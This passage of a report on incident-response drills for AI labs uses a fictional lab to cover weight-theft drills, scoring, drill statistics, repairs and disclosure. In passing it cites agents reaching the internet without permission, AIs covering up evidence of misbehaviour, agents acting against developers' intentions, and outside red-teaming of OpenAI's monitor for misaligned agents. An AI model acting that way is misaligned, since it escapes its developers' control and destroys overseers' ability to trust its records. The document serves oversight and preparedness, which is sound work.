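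The engineer could stop real work by mistake. A special account that can only touch the drill's jobs would prevent this, but it wouldn't show whether the real account and shutdown tool work, so Wrenfield has the engineer use the real ones. Before anyone confirms the command, the engineer uses the tool to list everything it is about to stop, and a second person compares that list with the 64 jobs. This adds a minute or two to the measured time, which is acceptable. Researchers also save the state of their training runs an hour earlier, and the organisers avoid the week of a launch.

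HSEEP recommends appointing a safety controller and agreeing beforehand on how to pause or cancel the exercise. At Wrenfield, this person's only job is to watch the company's real services. Anyone can stop the exercise by saying "real world, stop", which nobody would say as part of the story.

The drill could also look like an attack to people outside the company. The day before, an organiser phones the cloud provider, the network operator and any firm that monitors Wrenfield's systems, and gives them the time, the account, the destination address and a number to call. The file's name and opening lines identify it as exercise material in case a copy goes astray. Normal monitoring stays on throughout because a real intruder could hide among the drill's alerts. One analyst follows up anything that didn't come from the drill's own accounts.

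Afterwards the organisers confirm that all 64 jobs have ended, delete the copy on the outside server and remove the drill's accounts. They may want to put the decoy back in the weight store with an alarm on it, since nobody has a legitimate reason to open it. SANS reports that Hugging Face's defenders wished they had set out decoys before July. An agent that issues thousands of commands is quite likely to touch a decoy that a careful human might avoid.

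The plans for both drills should stay off any system that Wrenfield's coding agents or the players can search.

### How exercises go wrong

A badly designed exercise can feel like a success, because everyone was calm and the answers came quickly. The evaluators should look for these signs:

| Fault | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Deputies attend | Players keep saying they would have to check with someone | Give the deputy written authority for the day, or postpone |
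| Everyone knew the date | The phone list was corrected the day before, or strong engineers swapped onto the shift | Announce a period instead of a date for drills, and check the playbook's edit history |
| The scenario solves itself | Players wait for the next inject to settle the question | Make later injects depend on earlier decisions |
| Nobody has to give anything up | Decisions are quick and unanimous, and the executive hardly speaks | Attach a cost to the decision, and have someone argue against paying it |
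| One person answers everything | The same name appears beside most decisions in the evaluators' notes | Send that person out of the room for half an hour |

A deputy can take an executive's place in the exercise if they have the authority to halt a training run. Executives take holidays, so that deputy may have to make the decision in a real incident and should practise it. If the deputy lacks that authority, the exercise tests a decision they would never be allowed to make.

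The lab can hardly keep the date of a tabletop secret, since CISA suggests sending invitations five to seven weeks ahead. It can keep the scenario secret, and the National AI Centre recommends that participants first see it on the day. Some preparation does no harm. If the announcement prompts someone to correct a phone number on the contact list, the number will still be correct after the exercise, but it won't be evidence that the lab usually keeps the list up to date.

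Organisers can check whether a scenario resolves itself by reading through the injects and imagining a team that does nothing. At Wrenfield, that team loses the full-size checkpoint before dawn on Saturday, and the thief can still issue new keys. If an idle team ended up no worse off than a good one, the organisers would need to rewrite the injects.

Sacrifice is the hardest thing to simulate, because an executive loses nothing by postponing an imaginary launch. Using the real launch date and a cost estimate from the finance department helps, as does having the executive write the email telling staff about the delay. The head of product can join for that inject and argue that four days is too long. If the executive gives way and keeps training running, the facilitator lets the decision stand and has the thief use a newly issued key on Monday.

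## Scoring the exercise and judging whether a lab is prepared

Wrenfield, the fictional lab, now has evaluators' notes from its tabletop and timings from two drills. Its executives will ask whether the company did well, and the evaluators can answer only if they agreed beforehand on what to count. Six measures cover most of what they need.

| Measure | What to count | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
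| Time to escalation | From the first signal until someone with authority to act knows about it | Starting the clock when somebody reads the alert |
| Time to decision | From the first signal until someone orders a stop | Treating "let's look into it" as a decision |
| Time to confirmed stop | From the first signal until a separate check shows that nothing is running or leaving | Stopping the clock when the engineer types the command |
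| Checkpoints located | Copies found, divided by copies that exist | Dividing by the number in the inventory, which leaves out forgotten copies |
| Contacts reached | People who answered and could act, divided by everyone the playbook names | Counting a voicemail |
| False alarms | Stops ordered over harmless signals, and the work they cost | Testing only with signals that turn out to be dangerous |

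All three times start at the same signal, so they include any delay in handovers. They depend heavily on which signal is chosen. OpenAI's July response took about a day measured from the alert of 19 July, 23 days from the alert of 27 June, and about eight weeks from late May, when a team first saw agents on the internet without permission. A lab should start the clock at the earliest signal that its staff noticed or its systems detected, even if nobody understood it.

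Evaluators should take times from system logs where they can, because people under pressure are bad at remembering when they did things. In a real incident, they have to use logs that the suspect agent couldn't edit. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI systems' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, since AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

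The share of checkpoints located is the hardest figure to calculate, because nobody knows how many forgotten copies exist. A lab can estimate it with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two teams search separately. One finds 40 checkpoints, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all the checkpoints, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The teams found 46 between them, so about four are still missing. This estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same places, so they should search in different ways. One could scan the storage systems while the other works from records of past training runs.

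The score needs to list which contacts were missed as well as the share reached. Reaching 18 out of 20 contacts is not a good result if one of the missing two is the cloud provider.

The exercise should score false alarms as well as speed, because a lab that measures only speed teaches its staff to stop everything. Organisers can mix harmless signals, such as a genuine backup, with simulated thefts. Suppose Wrenfield's engineers receive ten test alerts in three months, five of them harmless, and cut the connection every time. If each unnecessary cut stalls a $50,000-an-hour training run for half an hour, the five cost $125,000. Wrenfield should know this cost, even if it might reasonably accept it to protect its best model.

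### What a discussion can score

A tabletop exercise is a good test of decisions. Evaluators can see whether the right person made each decision, had the authority to make it, and used the facts they had. Evaluators should judge each decision by what the player knew at the time. An engineer who cuts off a suspicious upload has decided well even if the upload turns out to be a backup.

Evaluators can't use a tabletop exercise to measure how quickly a lab would respond, because saying "I'd revoke the key" takes two seconds however long the real task takes. They can time how long someone deliberates, as Wrenfield does with its first inject, but deliberation is only part of the response.

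Drills supply the other parts, and the total can be worse than the separate scores suggest. Wrenfield allows 20 minutes from a night-time page until the engineer has the command ready, 15 minutes to decide and 10 to stop a transfer, which adds up to 45 minutes if these happen one after another. In the scenario, the alert came 30 minutes into the theft. Even if Wrenfield met every standard, the thief would have 75 minutes at 7.5 gigabytes a minute, enough to copy about 560 gigabytes, or more than half of the full-size checkpoint.

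Wrenfield would do better to start from the loss it can tolerate and work backwards. To keep the loss below a third of the checkpoint, detection and response have to finish within 44 minutes. Detection takes 30 of those, which leaves 14 for an engineer to wake up and respond. Practice alone is unlikely to achieve that, so Wrenfield needs a faster alarm, a slower connection or an automatic cutoff. It should also occasionally run the whole sequence in one drill, because testing the steps separately leaves out the handovers between them.

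### How little a few passes prove

Suppose a lab fails a certain kind of drill with probability *p*. Its chance of passing *n* independent drills in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean record this long would happen less than one time in 20.

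| Drills passed, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A lab that has passed five drills in a row may well be excellent, but its record doesn't rule out a failure rate of two in five, because a lab with that rate would pass five in a row about 8 per cent of the time.

Wrenfield pages an engineer at night six times a year. After a year without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is still 39 per cent. Bringing it below 5 per cent takes 59 consecutive passes, which would take almost ten years at this rate. With a short automatic page every week, the lab could get there in about 14 months. Steps that take little effort, like paging, are worth testing that often, but a full shutdown of the research cluster is not, so the lab will always know less about how reliably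 the shutdown works.

Failures shouldn't discourage a lab from running more drills. Ten drills with one failure give almost the same bound on the failure rate as six with none, and the lab also learns something it can fix.

The formula assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real incidents. Announced drills break the second assumption, because they measure how staff respond when they expect a test. Fifty-nine passes in drills announced for weekday afternoons would be weak evidence of how staff would respond to a real incident on a Sunday night.

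Drills that are too similar can make a lab look more prepared than it is. Suppose six engineers share the night rota and one of them silences their phone. A random page has a one in six chance of failing, but the lab could pass every drill if the drills always fall on the other five engineers' shifts. In the extreme case, all ten drills depend on the same person or software, so they all pass or all fail together. They then count as a single drill, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 95 per cent instead of 26. Organisers should vary the hour, the person on call, the checkpoint and the cause of the incident.

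A drill record also loses value when the lab rebuilds the systems it tested, or repeats a failed drill until it passes and reports only the pass. Thieves don't choose their timing at random. A competent one might wait for a public holiday, so even drills on a fair sample of ordinary nights will make the lab look somewhat safer than it is.

### From findings to finished repairs

The evaluators should hold a debrief the same day, while people still remember why they did things, and circulate a draft after-action report within about a week. The report needs the timeline, the scores and what went wrong. Its most important page is the list of repairs. Wrenfield's might include these:

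| What went wrong | Repair | Owner | Due | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two automated accounts could open the weight store without needing to | Remove their access | Infrastructure lead | Same day | Each account tries to open a decoy and fails |
| The cloud provider's emergency number reached a sales desk | Obtain a direct line to its security team | Company lawyer | 14 days | Someone calls it on a Sunday night |
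| The decoy's backup copy stayed readable after the drill | Make the isolation tool cover backups | Storage engineer | 21 days | A timed drill with a new decoy |
| Log analysis stopped when staff switched off Plover 4 | Set up another developer's model | Security engineer | 30 days | An analyst uses it on old logs with Plover 4 off |

Each repair has one owner, because two people who share a task can each assume the other is doing it. If the owner leaves, their manager takes over the repair that day. Someone other than the owner should retest the repair under the conditions that caused the original failure. Rewriting a page of the playbook doesn't count as a repair until someone has followed the new page successfully.

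When a repair is late, an executive should either free up the people to finish it or sign a statement accepting the risk until a given date. The board then receives a list of every open repair, how late it is, what could happen in the meantime and who accepted the risk. A completion rate isn't enough, because a lab could close 19 of 20 repairs by correcting telephone numbers and leave open the one that would limit outgoing traffic. Setting up a committee isn't enough either, as the UK found after Exercise Cygnus.

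OpenAI's plan after the July incident shows how hard it is for outsiders to track progress. The incident response section of its technical report lists four changes but gives no named owner or completion date for any of them. OpenAI did say that its safety governance bodies, including a board-level committee, had reviewed the work, and that committee may well have a list with owners and dates.

### What labs say about their drills

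Outsiders can start with AI companies' published frameworks for handling severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared those of 12 companies and identified nine elements that many of them share. Eleven of the policies cover the security of model weights, and eight set conditions for halting development, but none of the nine elements concerns rehearsing a response. Drills were evidently not a standard promise at the end of 2025, although an individual policy could still mention them, and several companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, have published new versions since that comparison.

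The Future of Life Institute's survey asks companies to tick which parts of an emergency response they have, including a "full live emergency response drill/simulation in the past 12 months". In the 2025 edition, Z.ai ticked every part, including the drill, a named incident commander and a 24/7 duty roster. OpenAI instead described formal response plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations, but did not mention a drill.

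The answers had barely changed by the next edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026:

| Company | Answer on emergency response, summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Ticked everything again, including a full live drill |
| OpenAI | Described plans, thresholds and rotations in nearly the same words, with no mention of a drill |
| Anthropic | Referred readers to its published policies and transparency pages |
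| Google DeepMind and Meta | Took part in the survey, but the index shows no answer to this question |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | Did not return the survey |

Z.ai gave the most specific answer, and a regulator could check it, but the company didn't say what it had rehearsed. Z.ai gives away the weights of many of its models, so its drill may have been about withdrawing a faulty model from customers, which would be little help in a theft. The index's reviewers credited the company with some meaningful incident-response infrastructure but gave it a D- overall, partly because it had no published safety framework.

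OpenAI's silence doesn't prove that it held no drills, since the preparedness exercises it confirmed to Curi may include some.

OpenAI's later conduct is a better test of its answer. The on-call rotation existed, but less than four weeks after the survey's cut-off, its staff let the June test run continue. The escalation thresholds either didn't cover the agents' behaviour or didn't work, because the warning from late May never reached the leaders of the July response. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged weaknesses in how the company had responded to and escalated early warnings. OpenAI was still developing escalation triggers for misaligned behaviour at that point.

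The survey answer was probably accurate about the plans OpenAI had. Its main example was the company's successful withdrawal of an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, a public model. The survey also asked about internal deployments, but OpenAI's answer didn't mention them. The trouble in July came from an internal model, in a test that ran without the usual safeguards. Being well prepared to withdraw a product doesn't mean a lab is prepared to stop an experiment.

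The index has also found gaps in authority. Its reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. An outsider could learn more from five short questions than from another description of a plan:

- When did you last stop a real system in a drill?
- Did the staff involved know the date?
- How long did it take from the first signal to a confirmed stop?
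- Who can order that stop without asking anyone?
- How many repairs from earlier exercises are overdue?

### Letting outsiders investigate

Even a lab that answers those questions honestly is assessing itself. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log every incident in which an agent clearly acted against its developers' or users' intentions, then investigate the worst ones in depth. Outside researchers would lead those investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents across the industry.

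Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were on and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the company's planned fix would remove it. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. All this could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower early investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner.

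The proposal would give investigators much more access than METR and Redwood Research got at OpenAI, where they could not run the experimental model. But it is mainly about why models misbehave. The questions The Decoder lists don't include how long staff took to respond or whether anyone had the authority to stop the test. An investigation meant to judge a lab's preparedness would have to add those questions, and would need alert records, on-call messages and earlier after-action reports as well as transcripts.

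Some outside tests come closer to a drill. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee did something similar at Anthropic in March. Such tests are much better evidence than survey answers because outsiders tried to make the system fail, but they only test whether the system would raise an alarm, not how people would respond to it.

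So far, all of this has depended on the companies' consent. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that, while writing up the Hugging Face investigation, they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information during that investigation.

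Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testimony, and bring in groups such as METR to help. They argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise. In July, six members of the House of Representatives proposed a narrower bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department (Reuters, 2026). Audits can take place before an incident, so an auditor could watch a drill.

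### Publishing the results

Labs have two good reasons not to publish everything they learn from an exercise. A thief could use the fact that Wrenfield's engineers take 40 minutes to answer a page on Sundays. And if someone steals the weights through a weakness that an after-action report described a year earlier, the victims' lawyers will use that report to show that the lab knew. Labs still need to write the report, because without it nobody could track the repairs.

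The usual reply is that regulators or outside reviewers can see the results in confidence. In June 2025, METR suggested something similar for information about AI risks. A machine-written summary by PulseAugur describes tiers of disclosure, with companies sharing some material only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. It also mentions METR's worry that disclosure could give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks. The same worry would apply to drills.

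Two recent reviews of Anthropic show how confidential access works in practice, although neither was about incident response. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that they rested on material it couldn't show.

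So confidentiality can help reviewers get access, but the public may end up with a verdict and little evidence. That trade-off is reasonable for drills, as long as the reviewers can say what they left out. It works less well if the company can veto the verdict.

Confidential sharing also carries some of the risk it is meant to avoid, because a reviewer with a list of several labs' weaknesses is an attractive target. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reviewers can reduce this risk by reading the reports at the lab and taking no copies. A promise of secrecy is not enough legal protection, since a court may order a company to produce a document it showed to a reviewer in confidence.

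A lab can publish quite a lot without helping a thief. Wrenfield might write:

> This year we held six unannounced night-time drills and failed one. We held two timed shutdowns and met our standard in both. An outside reviewer chose the dates and saw the full results. Our exercises led to 14 repairs, of which 11 have passed a retest, two are on schedule and one is overdue.

This doesn't reveal which drill failed or what the overdue repair is. Having an outsider choose the dates also makes it harder for the lab to pick quiet afternoons. A reader can calculate that, with one failure in six, Wrenfield's failure rate at night could still be as high as 58 per cent.
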